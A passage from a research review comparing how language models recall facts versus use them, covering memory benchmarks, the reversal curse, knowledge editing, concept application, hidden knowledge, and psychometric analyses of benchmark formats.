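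The absolute scores could also be affected by GPT-5-mini both writing and judging the responses, and by the lack of a penalty for needless warnings. Neither could plausibly produce the gap of nearly 70 points between the control and the best search, since both conditions used the same judge and rules.

### When the model has the fact but doesn't use it

Requests in real conversations are usually less cleanly separated from the facts they depend on. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 Chinese group chats in which people had talked to an assistant. One group plans a trip for 1 May, then moves it to 30 April. When someone later asks for a reminder about tickets and costs, a good response uses the new date and counts all nine travellers, although the request mentions neither.

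The benchmark contains 1,374 direct questions and 1,021 requests for help. A judge model compared answers to the direct questions with reference facts and graded responses to the requests against a separate rubric for each request. EverMemOS, the best memory system on direct questions, used GPT-5.6 Terra to write its responses. It recovered 62.1% of the facts on average, compared with 57.0% for GPT-5.6 Terra reading the full chat history. On requests for help, EverMemOS scored 0.247 out of 1, compared with 0.431 for GPT-5.6 Terra with the full history.

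Across all 14 set-ups in the study, the rankings on direct questions and on requests have a Spearman correlation of 0.64. Most of the disagreement comes from two memory systems, EverMemOS and xMemory, which rank third and fifth on direct questions but tenth and thirteenth on requests. Without those two, the correlation would be 0.92, so recall predicted the ranking on requests well for most set-ups.

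These rankings compare different questions, so Hu and colleagues also identified 497 memories that appeared in both a direct question and a later request in the same group. Six memory systems recalled but failed to use between 21% and 27% of these memories. For models that read the full history, the figure was 11% to 16%.

Those percentages include memories that a system never recalled, which makes the loss look smaller. EverMemOS recalled 66% of the 497 memories but used only 65% of those it recalled. Models with the full history used 73% to 85% of what they recalled.

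Hu and colleagues then checked whether each unused memory had reached the model's input. For the memory systems, 36% had not, so retrieval had failed. The other 64% were in the input but had no visible effect on the response. Both kinds of failure were more common when the request shared fewer words with the memory. As word overlap increased, the share of memories that reached the input rose from 62% to 83%.

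An experiment that added two procedures supports this split. One procedure follows links between records to find missing evidence, and the other turns retrieved facts into explicit conditions for the response. In LightMem, 74% of unused memories had never reached the model, and the first procedure helped most, raising the score on requests from 0.139 to 0.202. In EverMemOS, only 14% had not reached the model, and the second procedure helped more, raising the score from 0.247 to 0.279. Both systems still scored well below the result with the full history.

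The 64% probably includes some memories that did influence the response. Under the rubric, a response gets credit only if it explicitly reflects the fact, so one that follows someone's preference without mentioning it could count as a failure. The judge model also tended to give too little credit for using memories when checked against human graders.

### Recalling a fact and using it in conversation

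*We Are What We Remember* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger gap in conversations with fictional characters. Its benchmark has 511 direct questions and 310 situations in which a remembered fact should shape the character's reply. For example, a user who has recently been anxious about a job interview says they feel low but doesn't mention the interview. A good reply might gently ask about it.

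Jia and colleagues compared three existing memory systems with their own, MindMem, which keeps notes on the user, the character and their relationship. They also ran a control that supplied the correct memory with each question or situation. In the control, models answered 96.67% of direct questions correctly but used the memory appropriately in only 50.65% of situations. Without any memory, they succeeded in 8.71% of situations.

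The benchmark also has direct questions about the same facts for 176 of the situations, which makes it possible to check item transfer. The second column below combines the paper's results for the two kinds of situation that make up the 176. The third column covers only situations where the system answered every linked direct question correctly.

| System | Used, all 176 situations | Used, after correct recall | Gap between recall and use |
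|---|---|---|---|
| Correct memory supplied | 55.7% | 55.6% | 41.0 points |
| Mem0 | 33.0% | 32.5% | 38.1 points |
| A-Mem | 36.4% | 32.6% | 37.0 points |
| SimpleMem | 36.9% | 30.0% | 35.9 points |
| MindMem | 62.5% | 62.6% | 20.1 points |

The gaps are large, but the comparison between the second and third columns matters more for prediction. If recalling a fact made a system more likely to use it, the third column should be clearly higher than the second. It is about the same for Mem0 and MindMem, and lower for A-Mem and SimpleMem. On this benchmark, systems were no more likely to use a fact when they had answered a direct question about it correctly.

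This is surprising, because a system can hardly use a fact it doesn't have. One reason may be that some situations have several linked questions, and one wrong answer excludes the situation from the third column even if the system had the fact it needed. The measure of use is also less reliable than that of recall. Cohen's κ between the judge model and human annotators was 0.60 for use and 0.86 for direct questions. Errors in judging use would make the connection look weaker than it is.

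Jia and colleagues also examined 100 failed MindMem responses. In 36, the relevant memory was missing from the model's input, and in 64 it was present but not applied. These figures match the group-chat percentages by coincidence. The cases were selected to fill quotas for different kinds of situation, so they don't give the overall failure rates. But together with the control, they show that failure to apply memories was a serious problem in MindMem, whereas in Li and colleagues' tests the fact rarely reached the model.

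The later task probably explains much of this difference. Once a model knows that the user has a cat, the right advice about lilies is clear. Knowing when to bring up someone's interview takes judgement, and a reply can be kind and sensible without using the memory. Over all 310 situations, MindMem scored 59.03%, against 50.65% for the control that supplied the correct memory. MindMem gave the model both the records and an interpretation of what the user might need, so some of its advantage came from help with applying the records.

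### When the later task is difficult in itself

Agents, models that carry out tasks in steps with tools such as web search, often need results from earlier work. *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemoryArena, a test of this with 701 tasks, each split into sessions that depend on one another. For example, an agent might buy a camera in one session and have to choose a compatible lens in the next.

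The researchers tested nine memory and retrieval systems and four models that kept the full history in their context. The systems' average success rates across the five task types ranged from 9% to 20%.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Average success, full history | Average success, retrieval systems | Average success, memory agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping for compatible products | 150 | 6% | 0% | 0% |
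| Planning group travel | 270 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Web search with added conditions | 221 | 4% | 19% | 15% |
| Mathematical reasoning | 40 | 18% | 23% | 16% |
| Physics reasoning | 20 | 46% | 48% | 33% |

The overall averages give the 20 physics tasks as much weight as the 270 travel tasks. With every task weighted equally, the best system solved only about 11%.

He and colleagues point out that memory systems score close to the maximum on existing recall benchmarks such as LoCoMo, which consists of questions about long conversations. But MemoryArena does not include direct questions about the facts its tasks require, so comparing it with LoCoMo mixes the difference between recall and use with differences in material and difficulty. Recall of an agent's own work may also be harder than recall of conversations. In *AMA-Bench*, by Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), GPT 5.2 correctly answered only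 72.26% of questions about the logs of agents' earlier actions, and many memory systems did worse than a model that read the full log.

Some MemoryArena tasks would be hard even with perfect memory. Each travel session requires a plan with 30 slots, many of which depend on other travellers' choices. Agents with the full history in their context also solved none of the travel tasks. Gemini 3 Flash satisfied 62% of the individual constraints on average but almost never completed a whole plan.

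Errors also accumulate over a series of sessions. In the shopping tasks, Gemini 3 Flash chose the right product 76% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would get all six purchases right in about 19% of tasks (0.76⁶). It did so in 12%. A model can therefore do fairly well in each session and still have a low success rate for the whole task, and the low rate gives little evidence about whether memory was the cause. He and colleagues report both failures to remember and failures to use available information. A control that restated the necessary facts in each session would help separate these failures from the difficulty of the task.

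### When useful memories don't change the outcome

An agent may also succeed without the memory. In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) ran a coding agent on 500 real software problems with four memory set-ups and without memory. The agent attempted every problem four times with each set-up and four times without memory, making 8,000 attempts with memory and 2,000 without. It solved 72.65% to 73.35% of the problems with memory and 72.95% without it. Memory made no detectable difference to the success rate but raised the cost of each attempt by 9% to 293%.

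A second model with access to the correct solutions then read the records of the attempts and judged what had happened to each memory. On average, 71.5% to 98.6% of the entries in a delivery were irrelevant, depending on the set-up. The agent also didn't visibly use 51.3% to 79.7% of the relevant ones. Both retrieval and application therefore appear to have limited the effect of memory. But the study has no direct recall questions, so it doesn't show whether the agent could have stated the memories it ignored.

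The agent could solve nearly three quarters of the problems without any memories, so ignoring a relevant one isn't always a mistake. Of the 714 memory entries the agent did act on, the judge considered 421 helpful and 16 harmful, while 64 had no effect and the rest were unclear.

Helpful memories were too rare to change the overall score much. They appeared in 383 of the attempts with a recorded result, or about 5% of the 8,000. If the agent would have failed 27% of those attempts without memory, as it did in general, then preventing all of those failures would have raised the success rate by only about 1.3 percentage points, less than the difference of up to 3.2 points among the four runs without memory. The agent still failed 89 of the 383 attempts (23.2%). That is slightly below its usual failure rate, but the difference can't be attributed to memory because the problems with helpful memories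 may have been easier or harder than the rest.

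## Experiments on facts and concepts learned in training

A model's lasting knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The model can't reread a fact in its weights as it can a fact in its context, and the form in which it learned a fact may limit the forms in which it can recall it. Researchers study this by training models on invented facts in one form and asking for them in another, by changing single facts in the weights, or by looking inside a model for facts that it doesn't state.

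### The reversal curse

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed that language models often can't do this. They invented celebrities, such as a composer called Uriah Hawthorne, and trained GPT-3 further on short statements about them. For one set of 30 celebrities the description always came before the name, and for another set the name came first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings.

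After training on the description-first statements, GPT-3 supplied the right name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1% of the time. After name-first training, it supplied the right description 50.0% of the time and the right name 0.0% of the time. It also gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. The failure disappears when the statement is in the model's context, so it comes from how the model learned the fact, not from an inability to follow the logic.

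A second experiment used real people. GPT-4 named a parent for 79% of 1,000 celebrities, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When the researchers asked for the child of each parent, GPT-4 named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. Every pair came from GPT-4's own earlier answers, so the 33% is the share of facts it could give in one direction that it could also give in the other. This experiment is weaker evidence than the first, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid questions about private individuals. However, Llama 1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

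*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that some statements have no valid reverse. A whale is a mammal, but a model that completes "a mammal is" with "a whale" has not shown understanding. A fair test needs facts that identify one person or thing in each direction.

### The same facts in multiple choice

Lin, Fu and colleagues (*Delving into the Reversal Curse*, 2024) trained six open chat models on the same facts about invented celebrities, then tested each fact with both an open question and a four-option multiple-choice question. The table shows the results for LLaMA 2 7B. The free-response score is the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in the response, so it isn't strictly an accuracy. Guessing would score 25% in multiple choice.

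| Order in training | The question gives | Free response | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 92.3% | 65.3% |
| Name first | Description | 0.3% | 64.8% |
| Description first | Name | 6.5% | 28.2% |
| Description first | Description | 93.6% | 26.8% |

In the second row, the model could choose the correct answers but almost never produced them. In the fourth, it could produce the correct answers but did no better than chance at choosing them. The other five models behaved the same way. The format in which a model could give the fact depended on the order of a few words in the training text, so neither format was always harder.

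To find out why, Lin and colleagues told four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. The models began with a name in 70% to 100% of cases. This works after name-first training, because the model can recall the description that goes with each name in the options. It fails after description-first training, because the model can't get from the name to the right description. One model incorrectly wrote that "Xavier Pendleton" had composed Hawthorne's symphony, and chose him.

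Lin and colleagues interpret the 64.8% as a sign that models do generalise from "A is B" to "B is A" when the prompt contains both A and B. But on their own account of how the models choose, a correct choice needn't involve any reversal, because the options let the model use the fact in the direction it had learned.

### Does training in both directions produce one fact or two?

Standard training has a model predict each next word from the words before it, so the sentence "A is B" trains it to get from A to B but not from B to A. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tested this explanation with controlled data and found that training on both orders made accuracy in the two directions nearly identical. It attributes the reversal failure to word order, not to a misunderstanding of what the reverse relation means. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, in *Reverse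 Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), got a similar benefit by also training on reversed text in which names stayed intact. The training method matters too. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored zero.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined what changes inside a model when such a remedy works. They hid parts of each statement during training and had the model restore them. On the invented celebrities, this raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 45.0%. BERT-Large, an older type of model, reached 86.4%. But when they never hid A, so the model never had to work it out from B, accuracy fell to zero. The remedy therefore seems to work by giving the model practice in that direction.

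The researchers also compared the models' internal states while they answered. The state for a fact was far from the state for its reverse, as if the model had stored the two separately. The comparison averaged over only 20 facts and could have missed a complicated link between the two. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a model that succeeds in two forms uses the same piece of knowledge for both.

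Language models seem to handle reworded facts better than reversed ones. He, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, trained models on 46 million facts from Wikidata, each written as a subject, a relation and an object. LLaMA 2 13B could reproduce most of them in that form, with a word-overlap score of about 82%. After further training on ordinary questions, the models also answered such questions better than models that had not been trained on Wikidata. They improved little on 1,050 reversed facts, but they had practised answering ordinary questions and had no practice with reversed facts.

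### Recognising a fact, recalling it and losing it

A weak memory of a sentence may be enough to pass one test but not another. In *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, Orhan (2023) trained 19 models on 600 new sentences. He tested recognition by checking whether a model gave a studied sentence a higher probability than an unfamiliar one, and recall by giving the model the first half of a studied sentence to complete.

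After one exposure, almost all the models had very high recognition scores, even when the alternative was a paraphrase or differed by a single synonym. None came close to perfect recall, which took most models three exposures. When Orhan continued training one of the models, GPT-J 6B, on news articles, its recall of the original sentences dropped steeply within about ten updates, while its recognition of them declined much less.

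These recognition scores come from comparing probabilities, as in cloze scoring, so they don't show that a model could correctly answer a question about which sentence it was trained on. The recall test required the exact wording, a stricter standard than most factual questions use. The models had at most 13 billion parameters and weren't trained to follow instructions.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) examines a related question in much stronger models, which is whether a model that gets a fact wrong never stored it or stored it but fails to find it. The study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it after reading the original passage up to that point. It counted as known if the model also answered four questions without the passage, getting each right in more than half of its attempts.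 Two of the questions tested the fact in its original direction and two in reverse.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Recall failed most often on rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited, but it could recall only 63.3% of the stored rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

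GPT-5 also recalled the facts it had stored more often in the original direction (82.9%) than in reverse (74%). In multiple choice, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models, and for nine they were easier. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the link in both directions and fail only to recall it. But the correct option again contains the name from which the model can work forward, so these results don't show whether the model stores the link in both directions or only one.

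Reasoning before answering let reasoning models recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most about 20% of those they hadn't stored. It also cut the gap between GPT-5's scores in the two directions from nine points to two.

Part of the large difference between "stored" and "known" comes from the definitions. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if the model passes all four questions. A model that passed each question independently 93% of the time would pass all four only 75% of the time. The passage, typically about 100 words, may also help a model guess. Neither problem explains why the difference is so much larger for rare facts, and this pattern is better evidence that recall is a separate difficulty.

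### Editing a fact in the weights

Researchers can also change a fact that a model already has. *Knowledge editing* alters a model, usually its weights, so that it gives a new answer to a particular question while everything else stays the same. Papers on editing methods have often reported success rates close to 100%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that much of this success came from how the methods were tested.

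When a model writes an answer, it chooses each word from the question and the words it has already written:

next word = Model(question, the model's own previous words)

The usual editing test replaces those words with the correct ones, a procedure called *teacher forcing*:

next word = Model(question, the correct previous words)

Suppose an edit is meant to make a model answer "Horacio Coppola" when asked whom the photographer Grete Stern married. If the edited model begins with another name, the test marks that word wrong, supplies "Horacio" and has the model predict the next word. The model may well predict "Coppola" and get half the credit, even though it would not have given that answer on its own.

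The usual test is lenient in other ways too. It cuts the response off at the length of the correct answer, gives credit for partial matches, and asks the question without any instructions. Yang and colleagues compared it with a realistic test, in which the model received instructions and wrote until it stopped. A model judge then checked the response against the reference answer. They tested six editing methods, making one edit at a time, on questions the model had previously got wrong. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B.

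| Editing method | Usual test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0% | 61.1% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% |

The average fell from 96.8% to 38.5%. The Spearman correlation between the two columns is 0.09, so the usual test was also nearly useless for choosing a method. Scores also fell for the other two models and on two older editing benchmarks, so unusually hard questions can't be the main reason for the drop.

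An edit can have an effect and still score low. Models edited with GRACE or WISE often gave the correct answer and then added something false, which the usual test did not detect because it cut the response short. Some edits also depended on the wording of the input. On Llama 3 8B, adding instructions before the question lowered GRACE's score from 99.8% to 41.2% even with teacher forcing, while the other methods lost 6 to 7 points. When the researchers made 1,000 edits to the same model in sequence, average success on the realistic test dropped to about 10%.

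### Testing whether knowledge is gone

Developers may also want to remove knowledge from a model, such as how to make a dangerous pathogen, and check the result with a multiple-choice test. A score near chance shows that the model no longer selects the right answer, but it may still be able to write it. The description-first models that Lin and colleagues trained scored near chance on multiple-choice questions about facts that the models could state almost perfectly.

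Free response alone is no more reliable as a test of removal, because the name-first models stated almost none of the reversed facts but often picked them from a list. These models had just learned the facts and nobody had tried to remove them, so the experiment can't show how often removal methods leave knowledge behind in one format. It does show that a model can fail in either format and succeed in the other. A removal test should therefore use both formats, include questions in each direction, and include the kind of passage that Calderon and colleagues used to prompt a stored fact.

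### Explaining a concept and applying it

A concept differs from a single fact in that a person who understands it can use it on new cases. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether models that could define a concept could also apply it. They used 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and seven models. After asking for a definition, they set three kinds of task:

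- **Classifying:** decide whether a given example fits the concept.
- **Generating:** write an example that meets certain conditions.
- **Editing:** change an example so that it fits the concept, or no longer does.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether models that could define a concept could also use it. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, then failed to complete a poem with a word that rhymed. The paper calls a failure to use a correctly defined concept a "potemkin", and reports average potemkin rates of 55% for classifying examples, 40% for generating them and 40% for editing them.

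Guessing would get half of the classification questions right, so the paper doubles the error rate to make 100% the rate expected from guessing. A rate of 55% therefore means that the models misclassified about 27% of the examples after defining the concept correctly.

It is also unclear how well these failures measure the link between defining a concept and using it. The models defined nearly every concept correctly, so the test contains too few wrong definitions to show whether a correct one makes correct use more likely. Some tasks also require other skills. Completing a poem, for example, requires recognizing which words rhyme as well as knowing the rhyme scheme, and a model that processes text in tokens may lack that ability to recognize rhymes.

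The paper argues more broadly that exams work for people because a person who answers certain key questions correctly almost always understands the concept, and that this may not hold for models. Some students can also recite a definition without being able to use it, so the contrast would be more convincing with results from people on the same tasks. Whether or not people and models differ in this way, a correct definition from these models did not reliably predict that they would apply the concept correctly.

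### Whether a model agrees with its own answers

A model can also contradict itself when it checks an answer it has just given. In 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but responded "False" to the statement that 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues, 2023) measured how often a model's verdict on an answer matched what it had generated. GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time. Training Alpaca 30B, a small open model of the time, further on examples where the two agreed raised its consistency from 60% to 93%.

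A model can be consistent but wrong, as when it names Sydney as Australia's capital and then confirms that answer. A model that approves every answer it reads will also approve its own, so a test needs to include some answers that the model should reject. Disagreement is still useful because it reveals an error without an answer key. If a model gives an answer and then rejects it, at least one of the two responses is wrong. The models in this study are now several generations old, so the 76% shouldn't be taken as an estimate for current ones.

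### Knowledge that a model doesn't express

If a model can reject its own wrong answer, it may have information that its answers don't reveal. Gekhman, Ben-David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such information in three open models. For each question they collected correct and incorrect answers, and defined knowledge as the share of pairs in which a scoring method puts the correct answer above the incorrect one:

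K = (pairs with the correct answer ranked higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" measures a model's knowledge of the answer to a question by pairing correct answers with incorrect ones and calculating the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The paper scores answers once by the probabilities the model gives them, and once with a small classifier trained to judge answers from the model's internal states. Measured knowledge was higher with the classifier, by an average of 40% in relative terms. In some cases the classifier ranked a correct answer above every incorrect one, although the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts.

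This is good evidence that a model's internal states can contain information that its outputs don't show. It is less certain how much of that information counts as knowledge. The classifier learned from labelled examples which patterns go with correct answers, and the model may have no way to use those patterns. The classifier also receives the candidate answers and only has to rank them, which makes its task closer to selecting an answer than to generating one. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some hidden knowledge is hidden only because the wrong question was asked, and that a better prompt could recover it.

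### One fact in three answer forms

A model that can give the same fact in several forms might keep one representation of it and convert that into whichever form the question requires. *From Parameters to Answers* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing a model's internal state directly. The questions named two countries, such as Kenya and China, and asked for the continent of one of them. The answer had to be a noun ("Africa"), an adjective ("African") or an invented code. For codes, the prompt included a key, such as Africa = dax and Asia = wug, but not the country's continent.

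As a model processes a question, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, or vector, for each token. Wei and colleagues recorded this vector at the end of questions with noun answers and averaged it for each continent. They then took a question with a different answer form, whose correct answer was Africa, and shifted its vector h by the difference between two of those averages:

new h = h + (average for Asia − average for Africa)

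If the two forms share a representation, the shift should make the model favour "Asian" over "African", even though the averages came only from questions about "Asia" and "Africa". The researchers compared the shift's effect with the effects of eight random shifts of the same size to rule out general disruption.

The shift worked for adjectives in all three models, which were small versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma, but it almost never worked for codes. The researchers gave each model six different keys and kept only those with which it had answered every test question correctly. That left five keys for Qwen, four for Llama and two for Gemma. The shift worked with one of Qwen's keys and with none of the other ten.

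One explanation is that nouns and adjectives draw on the same stored fact, while a code requires a further step that the shift doesn't affect. This would fit the wider pattern in which a model has stored a fact but fails to produce it in an unfamiliar form. However, the models in this experiment gave the correct codes before the intervention. The result therefore concerns how they produced the answers, and can't be used to estimate how often success in one form carries over to another.

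The evidence for a shared fact is also narrow. The averages came from six questions per model, and the adjective test used twelve. All concerned one relation between countries and three continents. The researchers measured changes in the relative probability of two answers, so a shift could count as successful without changing the model's answer.

Similar spelling could also explain the result, because the intervention came late in each model (layer 34 of 36 in Qwen, the last of 28 in Llama and layer 33 of 34 in Gemma), when the model may already be preparing particular words. "Africa" and "African" are so similar that a push toward one could easily favour the other without any shared knowledge of geography, and it would do nothing for "dax". Repeating the test at earlier layers, and with pairs spelled very differently, such as "Netherlands" and "Dutch", would help show whether the effect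 comes from a shared fact or from spelling.

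## Correlations across exams and benchmarks

Researchers can give the same test-takers several existing tests and see whether those who do well on one also do well on the others. Educational researchers have done this for decades with multiple-choice and written exams, and others have recently done it with language models and benchmarks. These studies can cover many more tests than paired experiments, in which researchers rewrite questions. But scores on two tests may correlate because the tests share a format, because they cover the same subject, or because some test-takers are better at everything.

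### Two abilities in two formats

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed separating the effect of format from that of ability by testing at least two abilities with at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table. In the invented example below, a group of students takes a history test and a chemistry test, each in a multiple-choice and a written version. The figures in parentheses are reliabilities, the correlations expected between the students' scores on two equivalent versions of the same test.

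| | History, multiple choice | Chemistry, multiple choice | History, written | Chemistry, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History, multiple choice | (0.80) | | | |
| Chemistry, multiple choice | 0.50 | (0.80) | | |
| History, written | 0.60 | 0.30 | (0.80) | |
| Chemistry, written | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | (0.80) |

The two history tests correlate at 0.60, well above zero, as they should if both measure knowledge of history. This correlation should also exceed the 0.30 between the multiple-choice history test and the written chemistry test, which share neither subject nor format. Campbell and Fiske say it should also exceed the 0.50 between the two multiple-choice tests, which share only their format. Finally, the pattern of correlations among abilities should be the same whichever method is used to measure them, but checking this takes at least three abilities.

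The method effect is the difference between 0.50 and 0.30. Both figures compare history with chemistry, but the higher one compares tests in the same format. These numbers follow from a simple model in which each score is the sum of an ability, a format effect and random error. Suppose ability accounts for 60% of the variance in each score, format for 20% and error for 20%, and the two abilities correlate at 0.5. Then:

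same ability, different format = 0.6

different ability, same format = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.5

different ability, different format = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

If ability and format each accounted for 40%, the three figures would be 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, and tests in the same format would agree more than tests on the same subject.

Campbell and Fiske found that many published results looked like this second case. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated their classmates' courtesy and honesty, and a word-association test measured the same traits. The classmates' ratings of the two traits correlated at 0.74, but their courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy scores on the word-association test.

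### Correcting for unreliable tests

Random error lowers the correlation between two tests even if they measure exactly the same ability. The standard correction divides the observed correlation, r_xy, by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, r_xx and r_yy:

corrected correlation = r_xy / √(r_xx × r_yy)

For the two history tests, the corrected correlation is 0.60 / √(0.80 × 0.80) = 0.75. It is still below 1 because the correction removes random error but not the format effect. In the simple model, ability accounts for 60% of the total variance, which is 0.75 of the 80% that isn't random error.

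Unreliability explains part of the weak agreement in the 1934 study. The word-association test of courtesy had a reliability of only 0.28 and the classmates' ratings 0.82, so the corrected correlation between the two is 0.13 / √(0.28 × 0.82), or about 0.27. The same correction raises the correlation between the ratings of courtesy and honesty from 0.74 to 0.91, so different traits measured by the same method still correlated much more strongly than the same trait measured by different methods.

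Correcting a correlation for measurement error amounts to raising the reliability of both tests to 1, as Nicewander (2017) explains in *Modifying Spearman's Attenuation Equation to Yield Partial Corrections for Measurement Error*. The corrected correlation therefore shows whether two formats would measure the same thing if there were no random error. Actual scores do contain random error, so the uncorrected correlation is the one to use when predicting a written score from a multiple-choice score.

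The correction also depends on accurate estimates of reliability. If someone underestimated the reliability of both history tests at 0.60, the corrected correlation would be 1, and the format effect would seem to disappear. *Meta-analysis of correlation coefficients* (2024) warns that coefficient alpha, a common estimate of reliability, can make corrected correlations inaccurate when its assumptions don't hold.

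### Multiple-choice and written exams

Rodriguez (2003), in *Construct Equivalence of Multiple-Choice and Constructed-Response Items*, combined 56 correlations between multiple-choice and written-answer tests from 29 studies, after correcting them for unreliability. The correlations varied widely, and the design of the questions explained part of the variation. The average was close to 1 when both tests used the same question text and significantly lower when the text differed, particularly if the written test consisted of essays.

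Removing the options from a question seems to make little difference to which students do better. Some of the apparent effect of format between two exams comes from differences in their questions. This matters for language models because most multiple-choice and free-response benchmarks have different questions.

One study closely resembles the invented table. Traub and Fisher (1977), in *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests*, gave 199 eighth-grade students tests of mathematical reasoning and verbal comprehension, each in a written format and two multiple-choice formats with the same content. They found little sign of a format effect in mathematics and weak evidence that the written questions in verbal comprehension measured something different.

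Another way to compare formats is to see how well each predicts an outside result, as Schult and Sparfeldt (2016) did with two large international school assessments. Scores on multiple-choice and written reading questions both correlated at about 0.5 with German pupils' grades in German, with a difference of 0.01. For mathematics the difference was 0.02, in favour of multiple choice. The multiple-choice reading questions were more precise for average readers, and the written ones for the weakest and strongest.

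*Do Constructed-Response and Multiple-Choice Questions Measure the Same Thing?* reaches the opposite conclusion using data from several years of university economics classes. The part of students' written scores that their multiple-choice scores could not explain predicted their results on a later exam and in other courses. This shows that the written questions added useful information, but it is weaker evidence that they measured a different ability, because a second multiple-choice test would also have added information by averaging out some of the random error.

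### Why models may differ from students

Models in one comparison may differ more than a thousandfold in size, so their abilities can vary more widely than those of students in the same school year, who have had similar lessons. Scores on almost any two tests correlate across such a wide range of ability.

Scores in different formats could also correlate less for models than for students for other reasons. A scoring program may miss a correct answer in an unexpected form that a teacher could recognise. Models can also learn a fact in a way that lets them choose it from a list but not state it. When the question text was the same in both formats, Rodriguez found correlations close to 1 for people, but the paired experiments by Chandak and colleagues found that removing the options changed the ranking of models.

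Federiakin (2025) points out in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* that benchmarks usually have so many questions that random error is very small, but that psychometric methods also need many test-takers. The number of models is often small, and versions of one model by the same developer are hardly independent. Benchmarks also tend to define what they measure more vaguely than human tests do.

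### Fifty-three models on 56 benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's reasoning to language models. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, using up to 1,000 questions from each. Seventeen measure capabilities and 39 measure safety.

The researchers assigned each benchmark to one of 11 concepts, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal (declining harmful requests). They based the assignments on what the benchmarks' makers said they measured and, where possible, on the categories used by HELM, an earlier large evaluation project. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely outscored the median one, and four more whose rankings seemed to reflect how well models followed an answer format. For each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, they calculated the Spearman correlation between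 the two benchmarks' rankings of the models.

The format analysis covered only the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, because each of these concepts had benchmarks scored in more than one way. The three formats were multiple choice, free response scored by exact match, and free response scored by a model judge. The judges followed each benchmark's own instructions for deciding whether a response was a refusal.

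The researchers then asked whether two benchmarks ranked the models more similarly when they shared a concept or when they shared a format. A regression estimated both influences together:

correlation of a pair = constant + β_concept × (same concept) + β_format × (same format) + error

"Same concept" and "same format" are 1 if the two benchmarks match and 0 if they don't. Each coefficient describes the influence of one variable with the other held fixed. Each benchmark appears in many pairs, which makes ordinary significance tests unsuitable. The partial Mantel test instead shuffles the benchmarks many times and counts how often this produces a coefficient as large as the real one.

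| Formats compared | β_format | β_concept |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, exact match and model judge | 0.275 | 0.138 |
| Model judge and everything else | 0.526 | −0.058 |

When the researchers divided the benchmarks into three formats, a shared format and a shared concept were both statistically significant predictors of similar rankings, but format was the stronger one. When they distinguished only between model-judged and other benchmarks, only a shared format predicted more similar rankings. The paper doesn't say whether the coefficients are standardised, so they are best used to compare format with concept.

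Desai and colleagues also grouped the benchmarks by how similarly they ranked the models. Most model-judged benchmarks formed a clear group. Multiple-choice and exactly scored free-response benchmarks did not separate cleanly from each other, so the grouping isn't evidence that those two formats rank models very differently.

This result is also limited evidence that the formats rank models alike. The researchers usually allowed only 5 tokens for a multiple-choice answer and 10 for a short free response, so many models had no room to write out their reasoning. Models that reason after seeing the answer options can gain much more from them.

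### What else separates the model-judged tests

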